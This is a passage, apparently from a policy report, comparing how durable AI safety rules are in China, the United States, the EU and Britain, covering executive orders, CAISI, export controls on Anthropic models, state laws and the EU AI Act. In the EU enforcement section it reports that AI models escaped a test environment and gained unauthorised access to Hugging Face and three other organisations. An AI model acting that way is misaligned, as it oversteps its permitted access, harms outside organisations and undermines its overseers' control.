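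Neither side agreed to slow down. That month China's foreign ministry had dismissed a call by Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' backing produces "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies able to test models, agree on thresholds and follow through. An incident line could still be valuable in a crisis, but it doesn't bind anyone to avoid one.

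China has made a stronger legal commitment to a body it founded, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China has so much influence as host and founder that it is unlikely to let the organisation constrain it.

### If Beijing changed its mind

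If the leadership decided that catching up with American AI mattered more than caution, the CAC could rewrite its interim measures without a vote in the legislature, and TC260 could leave loss of control out of next September's framework. A general law would be slower to change, but the full National People's Congress has never voted down a bill, and in 2018 it voted 2,958 to two to abolish the limit on presidential terms.

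Still, there are good reasons to think party control makes safety rules durable. China has no opposition party that could repeal them, and companies can't realistically ask a court to strike them down. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", and an official who openly ignored that would be taking a personal risk. The party can also impose a rule on every domestic developer at once, so none can argue that a Chinese rival would release the model anyway. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, sees a "willingness to slow model releases" in Beijing, which regards the AI race as a decade-long contest.

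The end of zero-Covid is the best evidence for the other view. Xi defended the policy at the party congress in October 2022. After protests in late November, the government dropped most of it on 7 December, when many of the very old were not fully vaccinated. Estimates of the deaths that followed range from several hundred thousand to almost two million. If the government could so quickly drop a policy closely identified with Xi and enforced by millions of people, a paragraph in a voluntary framework could be dropped just as quickly.

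The same freedom also lets the government impose restrictions quickly. In July 2021 it banned nearly all for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which cost shareholders tens of billions of dollars. After a frightening AI accident, it could probably halt a whole class of models faster than any democracy could.

Chinese leaders face informal resistance. A national property tax has been stalled for more than a decade because local governments, homeowners and many officials who own flats dislike it. The CAC softened its generative AI rules after companies and academics criticised the draft. But the ministries in charge of industry and planning have strong reasons to push adoption, and in Lee's account the researchers who worry most about catastrophe have far less authority than those ministries or the security services.

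So the content controls will probably last longer than the rules on catastrophic risk. Content controls protect the party, and a large bureaucracy enforces them, as one did for the one-child policy. The rules on catastrophic risk depend mainly on the leaders' continued interest. The risk of cyberattacks may be an exception, because the security services share the researchers' concern about it. Chen wrote in September that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and a ministry that believes this has a motive to restrain similar models at home.

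## United States AI safety policy since 2023

Federal AI safety policy since 2023 has mostly consisted of executive orders, voluntary agreements and decisions by cabinet secretaries, which a president can change alone. Unlike China's leaders, who can drop a safety rule without asking anyone outside the party, an American president needs Congress to repeal a law. But Congress has never passed a general law on frontier AI. Joe Biden created most of the federal policy, and Donald Trump revoked the main executive order on his first day back in office. In 2026, Trump's officials restored some of Biden's policies after a new model alarmed them.

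### Biden's order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strictest requirement applied to any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protections against model theft, and its safety test results, but the order gave nobody the power to stop a release. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

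In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finalized it when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he told agencies to find and undo anything done under it that held back American AI. The repeal carried little political or legal risk, because his party had promised it in its 2024 platform and no company was likely to sue to keep a reporting requirement.

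Some of Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI survived. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced his guidance but kept the requirements for a chief AI officer in each agency and minimum precautions for high-impact uses. Congress had passed laws in 2020 and 2022 requiring guidance of this kind, so the new administration could rewrite it but couldn't simply scrap it.

### How long executive orders last

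Some executive orders, like the Mexico City policy, are revoked and reinstated as the presidency changes parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives another example: between 1992 and 2009, four presidents in a row imposed or reversed a rule requiring federal contractors to tell workers they don't have to join a union.

Presidents issued nearly 6,500 executive orders between 1937 and January 2021 and have never revoked about three-quarters of them. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) used survival analysis to estimate how an order's risk of revocation changes with its original features and the political climate it later faces. Orders were more likely to be revoked when a later president disagreed with the one who had signed them. They were also more likely to be revoked if one party had controlled both the White House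 and Congress at the signing, probably because the president had less need to compromise.

Political scientists who later extended her data to 2021 estimated that an order had about an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. That chance rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party, and by about 3 if one party held the White House and both chambers of Congress when the order was signed. Biden signed his AI order while Republicans held the House, so on these averages it had well under a one-in-five chance of being revoked in the next term, but Trump revoked it on the first day of that term.

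The average survival rates overstate how often controversial orders last because they include many routine ones. Suppose presidents issue 80 routine orders and 20 controversial ones, and later presidents revoke 12 of the routine orders and 14 of the controversial ones. Then 74% of all the orders survive, but only 30% of the controversial ones do.

Researchers often exclude purely ceremonial orders, such as those closing federal offices for a holiday. But many of the remaining orders took full effect at once, for example by selling land or opening secret files, and a later president gains little by revoking those. The same later study found that presidents had revoked 21% of orders whose consequences are hard to reverse and 30% of the rest.

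Revocation can also come too late to matter. In 2015, Obama recalled some military equipment that the government had given to local police, including tracked armoured vehicles. By the time Trump revoked that order in 2017, the government had scrapped much of the equipment, including vehicles in Michigan that the National Guard blew up in target practice. The revocation had no practical effect on what police received.

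Biden's reporting requirement worked only while someone enforced it, and most modern executive orders have the same weakness. Until the early 1950s, a majority of orders directly changed what the government owned or whom it employed, but since the Reagan years only about a fifth have done so. A survival rate based on orders going back to 1937 therefore overstates how likely a new order is to last.

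### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Two days after Biden signed his order, his administration announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The order's text doesn't mention the institute, although *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) describes it as a creation of the order. The Commerce Department set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that Congress had already directed to work on AI measurement and standards. Revoking the order therefore didn't close the institute.

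That explains why the institute didn't end automatically, but not why the new administration kept it. No law required the institute to exist, and the commerce secretary could have closed it with a memo. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and non-profit groups had asked Congress to make it permanent. Congress didn't, but it did fund the institute. The institute's skills were also useful to an administration that wanted to know how capable Chinese models were.

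In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Advance the science of AI safety and reduce risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | Spread American AI, track competition with China, keep American AI secure |
| Director | Elizabeth Kelly, who left soon after Trump's inauguration | Chris Fall, since April 2026 |
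| Yearly budget | Up to $10 million | About $11 million, with $28 million requested for 2027 |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google, Microsoft and xAI added in 2026 |

CAISI's mission changed in substance, but its work changed less. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, none of which was protecting the American public from American models. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes plans for CAISI to test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, much as the old institute did. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

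Unlike many of the policies in earlier chapters, which survived in name only, this one kept a fair amount of its substance even though it lost its name.

Staffing was less stable. Kelly had gone to work for Anthropic. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. Unnamed officials then told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him. This sort of trouble is hard to avoid when the most experienced candidates come from the companies being tested.

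The testing unit, now called CAISI, was short of money under both presidents. Congress offered it up to $10 million in 2024 and again in 2026. In January 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed at a House hearing that CAISI could use more, as FedScoop (2026) reported. The budget request for 2027 would multiply CAISI's funding by about two and a half but cut NIST, which CAISI relies on for buildings and expertise, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of that cut would come from local projects that Congress had added.

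### Mythos changes minds

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. Until then, the Trump administration had spent a year "systematically dismantling" Biden's safety efforts, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Within a month of the announcement, it was planning safety measures of its own. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, went further than Biden's executive order had, saying that future models should go through a process and be released to the public once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug".

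In early May CAISI announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Officials soon told it to take the announcement down because the White House was still working out its order, according to a source in Axios's *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*.

Trump signed that order on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies two main deadlines:

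- By 2 July, they had to prioritise the cyber defence of federal systems and set up a clearinghouse, with industry, to find and fix software flaws.
- By 1 August, they had to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary scheme for developers. Under the scheme, a developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before sharing it with other trusted partners.

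The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court.

The order gave CAISI no named role but required the agencies to consult NIST's director. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. He argued that published results help other researchers and have exposed security flaws in Chinese models, and he asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

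Moving the work to the NSA has some merit, because the agency knows far more about hacking than NIST does and publishing exactly how a model breaks into a bank would be foolish. But the government can quietly ignore a classified benchmark result, and opposition politicians cannot quote it. Any influence Britain's Climate Change Committee has comes from its reports being public.

### Eighteen days without Fable

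The order ruled out using its provisions to require licences. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law, directing Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

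The department used export controls, which normally stop sensitive goods and know-how from leaving the country. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the move unprecedented because it applied the law to people merely using a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government did not publish the directive at first, so lawyers had to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

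Anthropic didn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear" and based on technical facts, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to tell the company that it no longer needed a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days.

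On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day, the White House presented an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

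### Did the danger bring the policy back?

In 2026, US officials who had dismissed safety testing took it up within weeks of seeing a dangerous model, even though the same party held power throughout and there was no presidential election. The Dutch, by contrast, built the Delta Works only after a flood killed 1,836 people. If each new model makes the risk clearer, perhaps any government will eventually adopt a safety policy, whatever it said in its campaign, and turnover might matter less than feared.

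The June order only partly revives Biden's policy. Biden's order covered models that might help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or evade human control, as well as those good at hacking. The June order's test covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help design a pathogen might never qualify. Officials accepted the danger of hacking after Mythos demonstrated it, but they have done little to apply that lesson to other dangers. Biden's order also required developers to report on models above a threshold, whereas the new scheme is voluntary.

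The Fable suspension fits the theory even less well. If danger alone had driven it, the department would probably have stated a threshold that applied to every company. It acted only against Anthropic, which the administration had already labelled a national security threat for refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Anthropic may have fixed whatever worried the government in those 18 days, and the timing may be unrelated to the earlier dispute, but outsiders had no standard for checking either explanation.

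The government acted out of alarm, and it could act quickly because it had discretion. The same discretion will let it change course quickly next time. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that policy is harder to predict because the administration readily shifts with the president's views.

Some arithmetic shows why a policy that comes and goes is worse than it sounds. Suppose that each year there is a 30% chance that the president drops the policy if it is in force, and the same chance that he restores it if it isn't. A policy in force today will then be in force in year *T* with probability

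(1 + (1 − 2 × 0.3)^*T*) / 2

The chance that the policy is in force after five years is about 51%, and the chance that it has been in force the whole time is 0.7^5, or about 17%. A temporary lapse in a tax loses some revenue, but if a rule meant to catch dangerous models lapses, a single release during the gap could cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent, particularly if the developer publishes the weights.

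Discretion also has an advantage. Congress would have needed months or years to respond to Mythos, and a statute written in 2023 might have required officials to look for the wrong thing.

### California and New York

While federal policy shifted back and forth, two large states passed laws that no president can revoke. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's revoked order. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is a small amount for companies this large.

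New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging around rules of this type, which require companies to publish a safety framework but let them decide most of its content.

Only three things can remove these laws: the states themselves, a court, or Congress. That has made Congress the target of everyone who wants them gone:

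| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing them, in a budget bill | The House passed it and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one |
| December 2025 | Clause in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order to sue states and withhold some federal money | Both state laws stayed on the books |
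| June 2026 | Three-year override in a bipartisan draft | The sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
| October 2026 | Partial override in a draft that Anthropic circulated | Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording |

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, is the most interesting of these because it would have created federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for overriding state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the override applied to state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but still thought it would do more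 harm than good unless Congress removed the override.

Supporters of a federal override reasonably argue that a model is the same in California and New York, and that fifty sets of rules would add a lot of paperwork for little extra safety. But this kind of trade replaces state laws, which are beyond a president's control, with a federal scheme that a president can underfund. If the next administration lost interest, the states would have no rules in place until the three years ended.

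### Three bills and an essay

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte first introduced in July. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Republican Celeste Maloy and two Democrats had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

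Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out a fourth plan in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| | Who tests | Who decides | If the government does nothing |
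|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | New Commerce Department regulator, which can block dangerous models | The company can release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | New Commerce Department regulator, which must approve each advanced model | The company must wait |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce secretary, who can block a release, and CAISI, which can limit the pace of development | The company can release if it meets federal standards |
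| Amodei's plan | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the company | A government body | The company can go ahead after any waiting period |

All three bills give the decision to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably also dismiss the head of any new regulator there, or of any federal agency that Amodei's plan relied on.

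Funding is a second weak point. An office in the Commerce Department, such as CAISI, normally depends on Congress to vote it money each year, unless the law gives it fees or some other income. Repealing a law takes a majority in both chambers, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature (or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto). Cutting off funding is easier, because a regulator with no permanent funding gets nothing unless Congress acts. Opponents who could not repeal the FRONTIER Act might still keep its regulator at the size of CAISI.

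The part of each proposal that doesn't need the regulator would be the hardest to weaken. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Victims could enforce that themselves, though only after the harm had occurred. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would create steady business for independent testing firms, which would then have a reason to lobby to keep those laws. But firms that want to be hired again may be lenient with the companies they test.

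The MONITOR Act forbids a release until the regulator approves it, which makes the act the hardest of the three to sabotage by leaving posts empty and the most burdensome for industry. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. If they are right, the government already exercises something close to the licensing power that it said in its June order it wasn't creating.

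The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put CAISI's authority in a statute for the first time and let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028 and have only four months to gain supporters before the next president takes office.

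### What the companies want

On 16 October, a month before Amodei's essay, Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the part that would override state laws.

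Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved, since the government had just switched off its best models for 18 days. But between June and November, the company and its chief executive backed three different versions of the power to block a model, so their support for a strong law in 2026 is weak evidence of what they will support when the law first stops them from releasing a model.

David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford auditors more easily than small ones, but the waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture because it would mainly affect the leading companies.

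### The calendar

As of 4 December 2026, none of these proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

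Democrats will then control Congress, which should help the current proposals pass, since Democrats wrote most of them. The proposals will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Maloy is the only Republican who has signed on to any of the three so far. Obernolte, who co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act, is still in talks with Trahan about the new one.

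## The EU AI Act and the UK AI Security Institute

The European Union has a binding law on frontier AI, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Changing the Act requires the agreement of three EU institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, is a team inside a government department, with no power to fine a company or stop a release. Ministers created it by announcement and could close it the same way.

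European legislators postponed a large part of the AI Act days before it was due to apply. The UK AI Security Institute kept growing after the government that founded it left office, even though the Act should in theory be far more durable.

### What the Act requires of frontier developers

Most of the AI Act concerns "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those with sensitive uses such as hiring, lending or policing. A shorter part covers general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and agents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every company that provides a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

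Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Engineers usually estimate the number like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 operations, so the European rules would cover it but the Californian ones would not.

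The developer of such a model must test it (including by attacking its safeguards), assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Large-scale harm includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

The Act sets out these duties in a few sentences, and a Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to write down in advance how much risk it will accept and to send the regulator a report on each new model. It must normally let outside evaluators test the model, and it must report incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

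Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, while Meta did not. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do, and the Commission has said it will ask them more questions.

### The regulator

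The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes. The duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Office could only ask for cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary
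- order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The AI Office has none of a central bank's independence. It works for the commissioners, who also manage trade relations with Washington. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports both the new powers and an American tariff threat.

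### Three institutions change their minds

Only the Commission can propose an amendment to the Act. The European Parliament must then approve it by a majority. In the Council, ministers from at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must also approve it. No single election replaces all these people, so the Act is much safer from political turnover than an American executive order.

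Veto players protect a law only while at least one of them wants to keep it. The European Commission proposed amending the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025), and the amendments became law just over eight months later.

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the pressure to October 2024, when national leaders asked for action on two reports by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi about Europe's weak competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause that would also have covered the frontier rules. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, opposed a delay. The Commission later proposed one. More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed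 the wider package of digital changes as an attack on fundamental rights.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final text passed in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun.

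| Part of the Act | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | From August 2026 | From December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | From August 2027 | From August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | From August 2026 | From December 2026 |
| AI in machinery | Most high-risk rules apply directly | Machinery law applies instead |
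| Staff training in AI | Ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support it |
| Duties of frontier developers | From August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's powers over their models | From August 2026 | Unchanged |

Legislators also made the Act stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission wanted to exempt companies from registering systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk, but Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement. They also set fixed dates for the delayed duties, where the Commission had wanted the timing to depend on when technical standards were ready.

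One small amendment did weaken the frontier rules. The original Act let the Commission approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU, which might have let it hold Meta to a Code the company had refused to sign. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removes that power, though the Commission can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

### Repair or hollowing out?

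The two members who guided the text through Parliament described it differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the change kept the law's structure and extended some deadlines (both in the European Parliament's *AI Act*).

McNamara's view has a good deal in its favour. According to the recitals to the European Union's amending law, delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission of their single contact point for enforcement, which was due in August 2025. Starting the duties on time would have left many companies unsure what the law required and many countries with nobody to check compliance.

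But the governments that were slow to set up their authorities also had votes on the delay, so they could use their own lateness as a reason to relax the law. Some of the loss is permanent, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt from most of them unless its maker significantly changes the design. The delay gives companies another 16 months to launch hiring software that may never have to comply.

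For high-risk systems, this looks like a repair that made the rules somewhat less strict. A second postponement in 2027 would be much harder to defend that way. The frontier rules barely changed, probably because they were already in force and the Code had filled in the missing detail, so nobody could plausibly argue that companies didn't know what to do. The cost of complying with them also falls on a handful of mostly American companies instead of thousands of European ones.

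The greater danger to the frontier rules is a shortage of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus gives the Office more AI systems to supervise and promises it "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which means the promise doesn't bind the people who set the budget.

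### The first months of enforcement

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended on developers' voluntary cooperation, which it often didn't get. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's statement in March that larger developers were hesitant to share information. After Anthropic announced Mythos, its powerful hacking model, the Commission spent months asking for access. In the meantime, OpenAI offered access to its own new model, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. A Commission spokesman warned that the Office would get access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August. Anthropic agreed to provide access in June. The approaching deadline may have helped, although the company had other reasons to want good relations with Brussels.

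The rules faced a real emergency almost at once. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI reported its incident to the AI Office. But Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main negotiators in Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

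According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. In September a spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes this as the first such warning tied to specific incidents.

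In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that each had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office had found insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

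The investigation may fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Office therefore has no authority over test accidents. Herbosch thinks that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that the duty may not cover future incidents. China's rules similarly exempt models that a company never offers to the public. Such exemptions made sense when a model in a laboratory could not harm anyone outside it.

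By early December the Office had not publicly fined anyone or restricted a model. This pace is normal for the Commission. Christoph points out that it opened cases against large online platforms within months of a similar law taking effect but imposed no fines in the first year. Recalling a model would be a far harder decision than imposing a fine, because European companies may depend on the model by then. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example describes the same problem, since a government finds it hard to refuse flood protection once people have built houses there.

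### Britain hires experts first

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to build up British AI and make it safe. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge in June and found that the department employed one researcher who specialised in frontier AI. He recruited others from universities and AI companies, and the taskforce's work soon shifted to safety.

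In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document said the institute was not a regulator. At the same summit, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release.

| | Taskforce, from April 2023 | AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | AI Security Institute, from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
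| Remit | Develop British AI, then study frontier risks | Test models, research safety, share findings | The same, with more on crime and national security and nothing on bias or free speech |
| Money | £100 million to start | Taskforce's yearly funding, promised to 2030 if still needed | About £66 million a year |
| Technical staff | One researcher at first | More than 30 by May 2024 | More than 100 |
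| Access to models | Promises from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | Patchy, then tests before some major releases | More than 30 models tested by the end of 2025 |

Companies were slow to keep the Bletchley promise. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the institute test a model before release. By December, the institute and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, had jointly tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

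Labour won the general election in July 2024. A month later it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but it left the institute alone. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute at a security conference in Munich. He said it would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech, and he set up a team with the interior ministry to study criminal uses of AI. The government did not need outside approval for any of these decisions.

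The researchers and most of their projects stayed, including work on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the change did little harm to the institute's work on catastrophic risk. But it showed how easily a minister can remove a topic from the remit, and a later minister could remove loss of control in the same way.

### The bill that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, repeated the idea in vaguer terms and listed no AI bill. In November Kyle said that a bill the next year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a public body at arm's length from ministers.

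By then Donald Trump had won the American election on a promise to scrap Biden's AI rules. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and newspapers reported that ministers had delayed the bill to avoid a quarrel with Washington. In June the government delayed it by at least another year because it now wanted to settle a dispute over AI and copyright in the same law. By the end of 2025 the government had not published a draft.

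Labour promised AI legislation while in opposition, when the promise required no trade-offs. In office, the party wanted American investment and a trade deal, and an AI bill threatened both. Breaking the promise also carried little political risk, since few voters had noticed it and ministers could point to the institute to say they were already dealing with the problem. The institute may therefore have made legislation less likely.

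### Why the institute survived

The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory basis, like the American agencies at greater risk in Lewis's study. But it has survived a change of governing party, and it was still testing new models in 2026, a year in which Britain changed prime minister.

The institute's expertise is the most obvious reason. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. If ministers dismissed this team, many of its members could earn far more at an AI company, and a later government would struggle to hire them back.

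The institute's scientists are also useful to ministers with different aims. Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety, whereas Keir Starmer's Labour government cared more about growth and national security. Britain's technology agreement with the Trump administration, signed in September 2025, included cooperation between the two countries' institutes.

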